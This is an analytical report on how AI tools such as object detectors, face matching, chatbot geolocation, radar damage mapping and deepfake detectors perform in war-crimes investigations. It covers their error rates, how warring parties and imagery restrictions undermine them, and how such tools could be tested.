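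Translation tools cover only some languages. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) holds evidence mostly in Burmese, Rohingya and other languages of the country. Its small language team handles eight languages, including Karen, Shan and two Chin languages (IIMM, 2025). The only AI translation that IIMM describes in its 2026 report is from Burmese to English, so testimony in Rohingya seems to depend on human translators. UN savings required the organisation to cut a fifth of its regular-budget posts in 2026.

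Investigators who search social media by keyword miss posts in which people misspell the keywords or use slang instead. Observatorio Global's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* recommends using models to score each post for signs of civilian harm, but only to filter posts for people who then check the incidents.

### A detector for cluster bombs

The best documented object detectors come from VFRAME, a project that the artist and programmer Adam Harvey started in 2017. It works with Mnemonic, whose Syrian Archive holds millions of videos, to find cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. According to the innovation foundation Nesta, students and researchers at Berkeley labelled hundreds of images by hand, but these were too few to train a detector, so the team began making its own images with 3D modelling software.

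Harvey and LeBrun (2023) describe the later version of this method in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*. It was designed to detect the 9N235/9N210, a finned bomblet common in Ukraine. Only hundreds of photographs of the bomblet existed online, and many were duplicates.

1. At a military bomb disposal centre, the team took about 200 photographs of a bomblet with its explosive removed, and built a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre.
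2. Software rendered more than 10,000 pictures of the model in different light, terrain and states of damage. It had placed the bomblet in each scene, so it could label the pictures automatically.
3. The team 3D-printed replicas, painted and muddied them, and photographed them outdoors. A detector that has seen only rendered scenes can learn the quirks of the rendering and then fail on real photographs.
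4. They tested the trained detector on 2,099 labelled examples in photographs and video frames.

The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 bomblet examples and raised 63 false alarms, so its recall was 98.9%, its precision 97.1% and its F1 0.98. Only 44 of the examples came from social media, where investigators would use the detector. Another 727 showed real bomblets without explosive, and the remaining 1,328 came from images containing replicas. If all 23 misses were among the 44 social media examples, recall there would be 48%. That is possible given the published totals, although the detector found the bomblet in the social media pictures that the article reproduces.

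Detectors may also find replicas more easily than real munitions. R&D World reports that a detector for PFM-1 landmines, developed at Binghamton University, did slightly better on 3D-printed copies than on real inert mines. Harvey and LeBrun warn that their figures depend entirely on a test set they have not made public, and that without a recognised benchmark, developers can too easily claim high success rates.

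The 97% precision would fall in a real archive, where almost no frames show a bomblet. In a 2022 pilot, VFRAME found more than 1,000 videos of a different cluster bomb, the RBK-250, among the Syrian Archive's 3 million videos, or about 10 billion frames, according to Ars Electronica's *VFRAME*. A detector that wrongly fired on one frame in 100,000 would raise 100,000 false alarms in that archive. Even if each error lasted ten frames, ten videos could be wrongly flagged for every correct one. Objects of similar shape are the most likely cause of such errors. Forensic Architecture, a London research group, found that a simple detector for tear gas canisters trained only on synthetic images confused the canisters with many other objects.

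Harvey and LeBrun suggest handling this by reviewing the most confident detections first and the doubtful ones when time permits. That is sensible, and finding 1,000 videos that nobody could otherwise have located is a large gain. But recall can't be calculated from that count, because nobody knows how many RBK-250 videos the archive holds. Nesta reported that experts still had to verify each hit and that the team had not finished measuring the detector's accuracy.

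Software can also miss evidence because it is too slow to check every frame. The full version of the 9N235 detector processes 43 frames a second on one powerful desktop computer, so it would need more than seven years to check 10 billion frames. A search on that scale needs many computers or has to skip frames. If the detector checks one frame a second, it has an even chance of missing a bomblet that is in view for half a second.

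### Matching faces

Face matching software converts each face into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are similar enough. When investigators search an archive for a known commander, a false match wastes a minute. Identifying an unknown soldier is riskier. If the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people, comparing the soldier with a database of 10 million people produces about ten false matches, whether or not he is in it. An investigator who accepts the closest match may accuse an innocent man of murder.

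Ukrainian investigators were already using facial recognition in April 2022, Black (2022) reported in *Facial Recognition, Video Analytics, Geospatial and Other AI Techniques Aiding Ukraine's Investigations* after the killings in Bucha. It may work less well elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for African and Asian faces than for white ones. Current software may have narrowed the gap, but a match cutoff that suits Ukraine should be tested locally before it is used in Sudan or Myanmar. Wounded, dead and masked faces also need separate tests.

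### What the investigating bodies have disclosed

In 2025 the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) was still exploring whether AI was usable for its work. A year later it had a computer vision platform that searches more than 5 million photographs and videos for designated items, including particular weapons and insignia, and identifies disturbing images to protect staff from trauma. Human Rights Myanmar's *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar* reports that the IIMM was already using AI on over 28 million items in 2025, which appears to conflict with the IIMM's own account for that year.

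The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) for Syria uses automation to match information about missing people from different sources, according to its *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026). Its collection had passed 1,100 evidence packages by April 2026, and a single package can be an entire hard drive (IIIM, 2026). Arabic names have many spellings in Latin letters, so a matching program that requires identical spelling would leave some families without an answer. If the program allows too much variation, it might confuse a missing son with a stranger who died, and his family could be wrongly told that he is dead.

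UNITAD, the former UN team that investigated Islamic State, used a Microsoft program named Zeteo. The Economist's *Catching war criminals* describes it finding known faces and scenes as specific as a boy holding a gun in twilight. According to an excerpt in The Living Library, one of its operators said that it performs well and typically finds what he asks for if the resolution is decent. That is one user's impression, and much war footage has poor resolution.

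Opinio Juris' *The Use of AI at the ICC* (2023) reports that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court announced Project Harmony in February 2023, an evidence platform with automatic translation, transcription, face identification and video analysis. The court presents it as a way to review and disclose more evidence quickly. The related website where the public can submit evidence had an English-only interface when Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court* examined it.

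None of these bodies appears to have published an error rate for any of these tools, though defence lawyers will want those figures too. The bodies have good reason to keep their evidence secret, but they could publish the share of known rifles that a detector finds without revealing anything about a witness.

### Asking a chatbot where a picture was taken

General chatbots can now suggest where a photograph was taken. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs each. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, an image search tool, and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had already found dramatic improvement since 2023. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Higgins compares the models to an electric whisk because they speed up the work but a person still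 has to check the result.

The test used only 25 photographs, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. They were also travel photographs, which tend to show places that other tourists have photographed, whereas a shelled street in Khartoum may have few pictures online and may no longer look like them.

Columbia University's Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify where and when news photographs were taken, and by whom. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that they were better at the place than the date, and better at the date than the photographer. A model that got the place wrong often got the other two wrong as well. Investigators rely on agreement between clues they have worked out separately, such as a shadow and a satellite image that point to the same day. A chatbot may derive the date from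 its guess about the place, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

In July 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, about a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza. One reply, which DW quotes, wrongly identified her as a Yazidi fleeing Islamic State near Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014. Another, in AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, gave the date as 11 August and named a Reuters photographer. People then cited the answers as proof that the picture was fake. Grok's account posted an apology, but later replies repeated the error.

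Chatbots have also misidentified photographs by the French news agency AFP. Grok misidentified AFP's July 2025 photograph of a starving child in Gaza as one taken in Yemen in 2016, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The Sun's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen* adds that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also misidentified an AFP photograph. The most likely explanation is that a new photograph is not in a model's training data, so the model matches it to an older, well-known picture that resembles it. If so, chatbots will do worst with photographs from the first days of an atrocity, when officials most want to deny it.

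Newer models still have this problem. In March 2026 Grok gave two different wrong explanations of the same war video, one in English and one in Arabic that linked it to Gaza, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). But the 2025 tests probably understate what the best current models can do. The GDELT Project, which analyses television news, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick out corrupted broadcasts from a grid of tiny thumbnails, which earlier models could not do reliably. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of models on war photographs.

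Investigators can safely use a chatbot's suggestion as a place to look if they then match the landmarks themselves. It does harm when people accept it as verification, as the users of X did.

### Who and what a search leaves out

Reviewers can reject false hits, but they never see the clips the software misses, and small losses at each step of a search add up. If removing duplicates keeps 98% of the relevant clips, frame skipping keeps 90% of those, the detector finds 95% of what remains and reviewers recognise 95% of the relevant hits, investigators end up with about 80% of the relevant clips.

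The missing fifth won't be a random sample. Developers build weapon detectors for distinctive-looking weapons that they can examine. Harvey and LeBrun needed an undamaged bomblet without its explosive, and chose the 9N235 partly for its unusual shape. They also set the detector to ignore a bomblet that has lost its nose and fins, because only a metal tube remains. Nobody can build a comparable detector for a rifle butt or a withheld food convoy. Searching an archive by weapon will therefore return plenty of evidence of cluster bombs but little of torture, rape or starvation, even if the archive holds evidence of all of them.

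Software also misses more evidence from older wars and from wars in poorer places. Harvey and LeBrun found footage from Ukraine measurably sharper than footage from the earlier conflicts they had analysed, so a detector tuned to Ukraine may miss more in Syria. Software does worst on clips filmed at night or on cheap phones, or sent over weak connections. The missed clips can include evidence that would help an accused person, such as footage showing that the building he shelled was full of fighters.

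### Footage that platforms delete

Software can search only footage that has not been deleted. In 2017 YouTube began to use machine learning to find extremist videos, and that summer it removed thousands of videos and some entire channels that documented the war in Syria. It restored some after Syrian groups complained. The software had learned to recognise weapons, bodies and the flags of armed groups, which also appear in evidence of atrocities. Often the same video is both propaganda and evidence, posted first by the killers and then by people trying to expose them. Platforms share hashes of known terrorist videos, so copies may disappear from several sites at once.

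The available counts of missing online evidence date from 2020. Human Rights Watch reported that year that 619 of the 5,396 social media items its reports had cited as evidence, or 11%, were no longer online. The Syrian Archive found that by June 2020 about 21% of its nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos, or roughly 370,000, were no longer on the site. Neither count separates deletions by the platform from deletions by users, who may have acted out of fear.

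The Syrian Archive had copied the 370,000 videos before they were taken down, so it could count them and still has them. The greater loss is the footage that disappeared before anyone copied it, which no archive can count. Automated systems now remove much of what they catch before anyone has seen it. Platforms have occasionally kept what they took down. In 2020 Facebook gave the Myanmar investigators data from military-linked pages and accounts that it had removed in 2018.

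In 2026 investigators still preserve online evidence mainly by copying it early, as the Berkeley Protocol advises. Witnesses can also bypass social media and send files to the prosecutor through the ICC's submission site. Since January 2025 Meta has reserved automatic removal for serious violations, but these include terrorism, the category most likely to catch war footage. EU law entitles users to a reason for a removal and a way to appeal, but this is little help when the user is in prison or dead. Platforms' public reports count removals by the rule broken, so outsiders still can't tell how many of the removed posts showed a possible crime.

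### A test of fitness for casework

Investigators most need to know the software's recall, which is hard to measure because relevant clips are so rare. If one video in 3,000 shows the RBK-250, finding 100 by random sampling would mean watching about 300,000. It is quicker to start from clips that investigators found without the software, through witnesses, field visits or local journalists. If they have 200 such clips and the detector finds 150, its recall is about 75%, with a margin of error of 6 points. The estimate will be too high if the other sources miss the same dark and blurry clips as the software.

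Measuring a recall of around 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 examples. The test would need that many for each condition that matters, such as night footage, broken munitions and heavily compressed video. For some weapons, that many pictures do not exist, and the developer should say that recall is unknown. False alarms are easier to measure. The developer can run the detector at a fixed cutoff over thousands of ordinary clips from the archive and report how many it flags. Transcription and translation also need separate tests for each language, scored on whether a search finds the names of people and villages.

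A fair test of chatbots would use about 400 unpublished war-zone photographs whose locations the photographers had confirmed. A sample of that size would reduce the margin of error to 5 points. The testers would ask about each picture several times, in English and in a local language, and would count confident wrong answers separately from "can't tell" responses.

An outside body should hold the test material, because publishing it would let developers train on it. Harvey and LeBrun give other reasons for secrecy, such as the risk of revealing where somebody took a picture in a war zone, and in 2023 they were working to set up a committee to certify benchmarks. The outside body would need to update its results often. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat repeated its comparison with 24 models two months after the first, because new versions had already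 appeared.

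## How warring parties mislead or block the systems

The error rates in earlier sections come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the software. In a war, armies and governments often want to hide their weapons, their losses or their crimes. They can change what is on the ground, alter or withhold images of it, or control the reports that UCDP and ACLED turn into event data. A government may withhold satellite images to protect its soldiers rather than to deceive anyone, but damage-mapping software still can't work without them.

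### Decoys, cover and repairs

Decoys cause false alarms. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Human drone crews mistook the copies for real launchers, and a detector trained on photographs of launchers would probably do the same, because a good copy has the same shape.

Camouflage can make image software miss objects. In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models struggle to recognise aircraft covered this way. This may be the closest thing to a documented case of a warring party deceiving image software, but Moore gave no error rates, and the tyres may also have been meant to protect against drones.

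Smoke blocks the view of optical satellites but not radar satellites. When Islamic State set oil wells alight near Qayyarah in Iraq in 2016, smoke hung over the area for months. A program that assesses roof damage from optical images would have had gaps in its coverage there, while one that uses radar images from Sentinel-1 would have worked normally.

Warring parties can remove evidence before any sensor records it. In El Fasher, nearly 60 of the clusters that Yale's analysts judged to be bodies were gone within a month. If a scene lasts two days and a satellite takes a clear picture every six, the chance of catching it is one in three. Daily pictures would catch it every time, so investigators are much more likely to miss such scenes when a company with daily coverage stops supplying images.

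Sites also change through ordinary repair. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a reported missile base near Kangavar in western Iran. Images from March 2026 showed damage to two tunnel entrances and their access road. Images taken weeks later by a different company showed freshly dug entrances and a paved road. An analyst with only the later picture would probably have recorded no strike, as would a network comparing it with a pre-war photograph. Coherence mapping would be more likely to detect the change, since new paving returns a different radar echo from the old surface, but it could not distinguish a repaired road from a ruined one.

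It is often unclear whether a warring party means to mislead these systems. After the American bombing of the Fordow nuclear plant in June 2025, Iran covered all the bomb craters with soil, according to MCAC's *Iran Update*. The soil would hide the craters from a crater detector whether or not Iran intended that.

### Laboratory attacks

Computer scientists can fool image classifiers by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the software classifies it differently. They have also printed patterns that make a detector miss a car photographed from above. These attacks, known as adversarial examples, work best when the attacker knows the target software or has similar software to practise on. A printed pattern must also work at a distance, at odd angles and in bad weather.

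No army is publicly known to have used adversarial examples in war. This is only weak evidence that none has, because neither side would want to announce it. Armies also have little need for them, since a tarpaulin or a wooden decoy can fool both people and software. For now, adversarial examples are a reason to test software before relying on it, but they probably don't explain the errors in existing damage maps.

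### Radar interference

Some air defence radars, including the American Patriot system's, transmit in the same band as Sentinel-1 and leave bright stripes across its images. Ballinger, who devised the pixel-wise t-test, published a tool in 2022 that uses the stripes to locate active radars. The interference is a side effect of air defence, but it can still corrupt a damage map.

In the earlier t-test example, a destroyed house whose echo fell by 3 decibels scored about 6.2, far above the cutoff of 1.63. If a stripe crossed one of the five wartime images and raised the reading there to 7 decibels above the pre-war level, the average fall would shrink from 3 decibels to 1. The wartime readings would also vary so much that the score would drop to about 0.5, and the software would miss the house. If a radar ran during all five passes and raised every reading over an intact house by 3 decibels,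 the score would again be about 6.2, and the software would mark the house as damaged.

Adding images from the satellite's other viewing direction would detect some of the missed houses, because the method keeps the highest of its scores, but the false alarms would remain for the same reason. Radar interference is a practical problem in the Gulf, where several countries operate Patriot batteries. Bellingcat's free damage map of Iran and the Gulf, released on 7 April 2026, uses this test on Sentinel-1 data, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026), a company blog post. It is unknown how many of the map's errors come from interference.

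### Altered maps

In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that the online map Yandex Maps showed squares of fake forest over a Russian military site near St Petersburg. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) calls the edit "a pretty poor effort". The patches of trees repeated, and images from other providers showed buildings and paving underneath. Strick had earlier found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on South Korea's Naver Maps. Google Earth blurs that area, but an archive from the mapping company Esri shows its buildings and roads.

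Purchased images can also be altered. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads where a weapons store stood.

Damage-mapping programs mostly use images supplied by satellite operators, so a doctored online map does not reach them directly, but it can still affect them through building outlines. If software traces the outlines from an altered map, the hidden buildings will be missing from the damage map too. An investigator or chatbot trying to match a clip to the altered map would find trees where the clip shows a gate and a water tower, and might wrongly reject the right place. Strick warns that a less repetitive edit, including one made with generative AI, could be harder to spot from the image alone.

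### Who withheld images of the Iran war

Companies and governments blocked far more imagery in 2026 than anyone is known to have falsified. Planet Labs, a California company, photographs most of the world's land by satellite once a day. *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, gives the fullest account of the company's restrictions after the war began on 28 February. Williams (2026) reconstructed the European Union's restrictions for Bellingcat in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*.

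| Who | What | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | 6 March | 10 or 11 March, when a longer hold replaced it |
| Planet | 14-day hold, now covering all of Iran | 10 or 11 March | 4 April, when a full block replaced it |
| Planet | Indefinite block on Iran and the wider conflict region, backdated to about 9 March | 4 April | Archive reopened by 5 July; some limits remained in November |
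| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | Tighter access under its own policy | By 10 March | No end announced |
| EU | 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 over Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank, and the eastern Mediterranean | 28 March | Still in force in late October |
| EU | The same delay over the Gulf of Oman | 15 July | Still in force in late October |

Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet's April block followed a request from the US government to all satellite imagery providers. Planet continued to release some images case by case. In early July it reopened access to about 250,000 images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). The public had waited nearly four months for the oldest of them. By November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East access, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to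 Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece by Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The restrictions had also reached Gaza and southern Lebanon.

Vantor denied that the US government had asked it for restrictions. The government is the largest customer of both companies, so it may not need to give orders. American law lets it order a company to withhold images, a power known as shutter control, but CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power.

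The EU did not announce that it was delaying the release of satellite images of Gaza. In July the Council of the EU published a decision on the Gulf of Oman, made at American request. It declared the decision void two weeks later, but Williams found that the delay continued. Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" on 5 November, a week after Bellingcat's findings, without naming the areas. The Commission said the measures were meant to protect European interests against possible threats.

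Such restrictions had precedents. Satellite companies limited images of Gaza in 2023 after the New York Times used them to report the positions of Israeli tanks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key providers of satellite images have begun to restrict imagery of Gaza*. In 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite firms to limit images of its territory.

The official reason in 2026 was that Iran might use the images to target American and allied forces. Recent images do help an attacker, but that justifies a short delay better than a long block. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem, and guessed that the reason for the indefinite one was embarrassment. Early images had helped reporters show that an American missile probably hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 175 people, and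 that American bases had suffered more damage than Washington admitted. Iran also had its own satellites and foreign suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American firms had stopped covering. None of this proves that Washington wanted to conceal anything, but the government that made the request was a party to the war, and the images had contradicted it.

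The effect on damage software depends on the length of the delay. A 24-hour delay makes little difference to a Sentinel-1 damage map, because the satellites pass over a place only every few days, but it matters more to a reporter checking a claim that day. Williams notes that when Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in late October, the 26 October images of the western half of the city came out a day late. With a 14-day delay, about 32,000 newly damaged buildings would go unrecorded at the pace of destruction in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

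When detailed images are blocked, analysts also can't label them to check the radar maps that remain. Bellingcat could still publish its map of Iran in April, but others could hardly measure how many of its detections were wrong. Radar also can't show what kind of building was hit or which weapon hit it. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes the loss of this detail as an obstacle to war crimes investigations.

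### False reports in event data

Forecasting models depend on the written record, which a government can distort by silencing witnesses. CJR reports that Iran blocked most Western media early in 2026 and cut off nearly all communications, and that Gulf governments detained dozens of people while suppressing images of Iranian drone attacks. Israel has kept foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently, and by August 2025 the Committee to Protect Journalists had counted more than 180 Palestinian journalists killed in the war. Satellite images can provide evidence when reporters cannot, so losing both can leave investigators with little to work from. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian harm, used Planet's images to help identify the Israeli vehicles likely responsible for killing the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in southern Lebanon in 2023.

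A reporting blackout lowers the recorded death toll, and the error continues to affect forecasts after the blackout ends. Suppose that 100 people die in a country every month and that a three-month blackout hides all the deaths. Conflictology, the VIEWS contest benchmark that repeats the past 12 monthly tolls, would then give a 25% chance of a month with no deaths. The false zeros would stay in its forecasts for a year after reporting resumed, unless UCDP's staff found the missing deaths and corrected the record. Mueller and Rauh's model would lower its estimate of the risk as the months without a recorded death added up, and the first death recorded after the blackout would count as a new onset.

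Inflated claims raise the forecast. If a government claimed 1,500 deaths in one of those months and the claim entered the database as the best estimate, Conflictology's average forecast would rise from 100 deaths a month to about 217. ACLED prefers the most conservative figure, which limits the effect of exaggeration but favours a party that understates deaths. Neither that rule nor UCDP's low and high estimates help much when the only report comes from one side.

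Warring parties can also mislead the systems with fabricated video. Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim control of Ukrainian areas that Russia has not seized, according to Bern (2026) in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. A local outlet might repeat such a claim, and a coder might then enter it in a conflict database. UCDP would ignore a capture in which nobody died, but ACLED also records changes of territory, so the false capture could slightly change the VIEWS forecast, which uses ACLED data.

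Each step in that chain is possible, but nobody seems to have documented a fabricated video that passed through all of them. Such a video is also unlikely to matter much in Ukraine, where many groups map the front line every day and one false event among thousands would barely change a forecast. A false report does more damage in a quiet country with few reporters. Under Mueller and Rauh's one-death threshold, a single invented killing there would be recorded as a conflict. Their alternative threshold of 50 deaths would exclude that killing, but an exaggerated death toll from a real clash could still exceed it.

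### How far cross-checking helps

The usual reply to worries about deception is that a deceiver has to fool every sensor and witness at once. The fake forest on Yandex and the false picture of Volkel both failed to do so. Comparing sources can also support evidence from a source that nobody would trust alone. During Planet's block, Iran released images that it said showed more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Washington Post reporters compared them with the last available Planet images and with coarser European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images appeared genuine. Across 15 American military sites, they found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment, far more than had been publicly reported.

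That check worked because older images of the same bases existed. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed the remaining doubt about authenticity. Genuine images can also mislead by selection, because a government has good reason to publish images of its hits and withhold those of its misses. Iran's release did not show all of its hits, since the Post's reporters found ten other damaged structures in older Planet images.

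Using several sources also helps only if they are independent. If two providers each fail to show a strike 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 4% of the time. If they fail together because one government asks both to withhold images, both fail 20% of the time, the same as a single provider. Planet and Vantor are both American companies with large federal contracts, and the EU delayed its free images of the Gulf of Oman at American request. Similarly, a death toll that appears in both UCDP and ACLED may come from one army spokesman quoted by two news agencies.

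Cross-checking is impossible where there is only one source. During a communications blackout, a village may have no video or reporter, and no usable satellite image because its houses are too small for Sentinel-1 and nobody has ordered a detailed photograph. A forecasting model then has only the army's statement to work from. A database can at least mark the event as one party's claim and give a wide range for the deaths. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, similarly says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that when images are delayed, findings need more careful qualification until they can be confirmed visually. But Emily Tripp, who directs Airwars, warned CJR that powerful people increasingly expect expensive satellite images before they believe an account of harm. If a warring party has caused images to be missing,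 marking an event "unconfirmed" may therefore help that party.

### Estimating the deceptions nobody caught

The known cases are weak evidence of how often deception succeeds, because successful deceptions stay unknown while crude ones, like the fake forest, get noticed.

With Planet's July release, researchers could directly measure how long damage in Iran stayed visible before somebody cleared, covered or repaired it. They could pick strike sites at random and follow each through the daily images from March onwards. If a fifth of the sites looked intact within two weeks, a survey that began after a 14-day hold would miss about a fifth of them. The same images would show which detections on Bellingcat's April map were false and which ruins it missed. Researchers would have to choose the sites from strike reports and from a random sample of the country, because a list taken from the radar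 map would leave out damage the radar missed.

Researchers can estimate how many altered places on maps they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 30 altered places by comparing map providers, another finds 20 by looking for repeated patches, and 12 places are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%, so its 30 finds suggest a total of about 50. The teams found 38 different places between them, which leaves about 12 that neither found. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the crude edits and miss the skilful ones.

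Ground surveys after a war can show how well decoys and concealment worked, but their findings can be disputed. NATO said that it had destroyed about 120 Yugoslav tanks in the Kosovo war of 1999. Newsweek reported a year later that a US Air Force team on the ground had confirmed 14, while NATO's own review, which also drew on other evidence, put the number at 93. Yugoslav troops had used decoys, but they could also have towed away wrecks before the team arrived, so decoys may not explain the whole gap.

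Event databases could label every entry whose only source is one warring party, and forecasters could run their models with and without those entries. A large difference between a country's two forecasts would show that false claims could change its forecast, but not that they had. To find out whether they had, researchers would have to compare the entries with witness accounts, graves and hospital records once people can speak freely, which in some countries takes decades.

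## Whether fabricated images lower the value of real ones

Generative AI can damage the record of a war in two ways. People may accept a fabricated image as real, or they may dismiss a genuine one because they know software can make convincing fakes. The second mistake gives wrongdoers an advantage, which the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend."

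In the early weeks of the 2026 war in Iran, it was common for people to believe fabricated footage and to doubt real footage. Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026) describes a fabricated video of the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper, collapsing. It had more than 12 million views before volunteer fact-checkers debunked it. Israel published three genuine videos of its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, amid rumours that an Iranian strike had killed him. A trick of the light made him appear to have a sixth finger, and a post calling the footage AI-made received nearly five million views.

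### What detection software catches

Some detectors look for faint pixel patterns that generators leave, and others look for unnatural changes between video frames. General chatbots that accept images can also flag implausible scenes.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, about 7,000 of them made or altered with AI. Over half of the source videos showed crime, disasters, war or surveillance footage. The team put every clip through simulated reposts on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X, because each repost compresses a video again. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine clips, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. Its AUC on the same clips was 0.93 before compression, but five reposts erased the pixel patterns it relies on and left it near chance.

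Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, got similar results with nine recent generators. They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used the generators to make fake continuations. Seven conventional detectors, which had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public test sets, averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these fakes. Five versions of language models tuned for the task caught 46% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

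Software does better with still photographs. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, many in support of false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best at telling them apart, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs.

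The table shows the results these error rates would give if 100 of 1,000 items that reach an investigator were fake. It uses the standard cutoff for D3, the detector with the highest AUC in the test by Liu and colleagues.

| Detector | Fakes caught (of 100) | Genuine items flagged (of 900) | Share of fakes among items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, reposted video | 14 | 9 | 8.8% |
| D3, reposted video | 74 | 395 | 4.9% |
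| Gemini 3.8 Flash, photographs | 60 | 14 | 4.3% |

The chance that a video is fake falls only from 10% for an unchecked video to 8.8% for one that passes WaveRep's check. D3 lowers it further, but wrongly flags 44% of genuine videos. Even WaveRep's result is optimistic, because the researchers set the 1% cutoff using the test's own labels.

Gemini's figures may also overstate its ability to detect fakes. Yu and colleagues found their fakes through fact-checks, disclosures by the creators and similar evidence, so the collection leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed. A model may also recognise a picture that fact-checkers have already debunked, or use a caption as a clue. When the researchers cropped out the surrounding post from 126 of the pictures, Gemini's recall on them fell from 78% to 60%. Another model, Kimi-K3, judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly on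 the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. A model could not draw on such information to check a picture of a village shelled that morning.

Detectors are also prone to rejecting the kind of footage that witnesses typically record. D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher for genuine videos with common camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain in low light, than for ordinary ones. A clip filmed on a phone at night during an air raid is likely to have both faults. If a detector wrongly labels it fake, a government has a technical-looking reason to deny what it shows.

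### How well people do

People may do better than software at spotting simpler fakes. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home on their own devices, people were right 78% of the time and the detectors 54%. Most of the detectors' errors were genuine videos labelled fake, while most of the people's errors were fakes they took for genuine. Pooling the roughly six human ratings of each video raised people's accuracy to 93%.

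Those fakes were face swaps made with publicly available tools. Whole scenes from newer generators are harder to recognise. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 69% of fakes from generators that anyone can download, but only 53% from commercial ones and 41% from the hardest, Seedance 2.0. Five reviewers all took the same 633 fakes for real, so pooling their opinions would not have helped with those. Gemini did little better than chance on them.

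Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 students and 13 AI specialists. Overall accuracy was 55%, and the specialists did no better than the students. Viewers called about one in three genuine clips AI-made, although nobody trying to discredit the footage had prompted them. The test had only ten genuine clips, so the exact share is uncertain, but the result suggests that someone who wants to discredit real footage can build on doubts viewers already have.

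In three experiments with 673 participants in total, *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* found that a fabricated video confession could still influence participants' judgements of guilt after they were warned that the video was fake.

### Records made by the camera

A camera can supply evidence that a picture is genuine, as an alternative to detecting fakes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this. A compliant camera computes a hash of each picture, then signs the hash and details such as the time and camera model with a secret key stored in the device. Editing software that follows the standard adds a signed entry for each change. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file has not changed since the last signature, and can read the list of edits.

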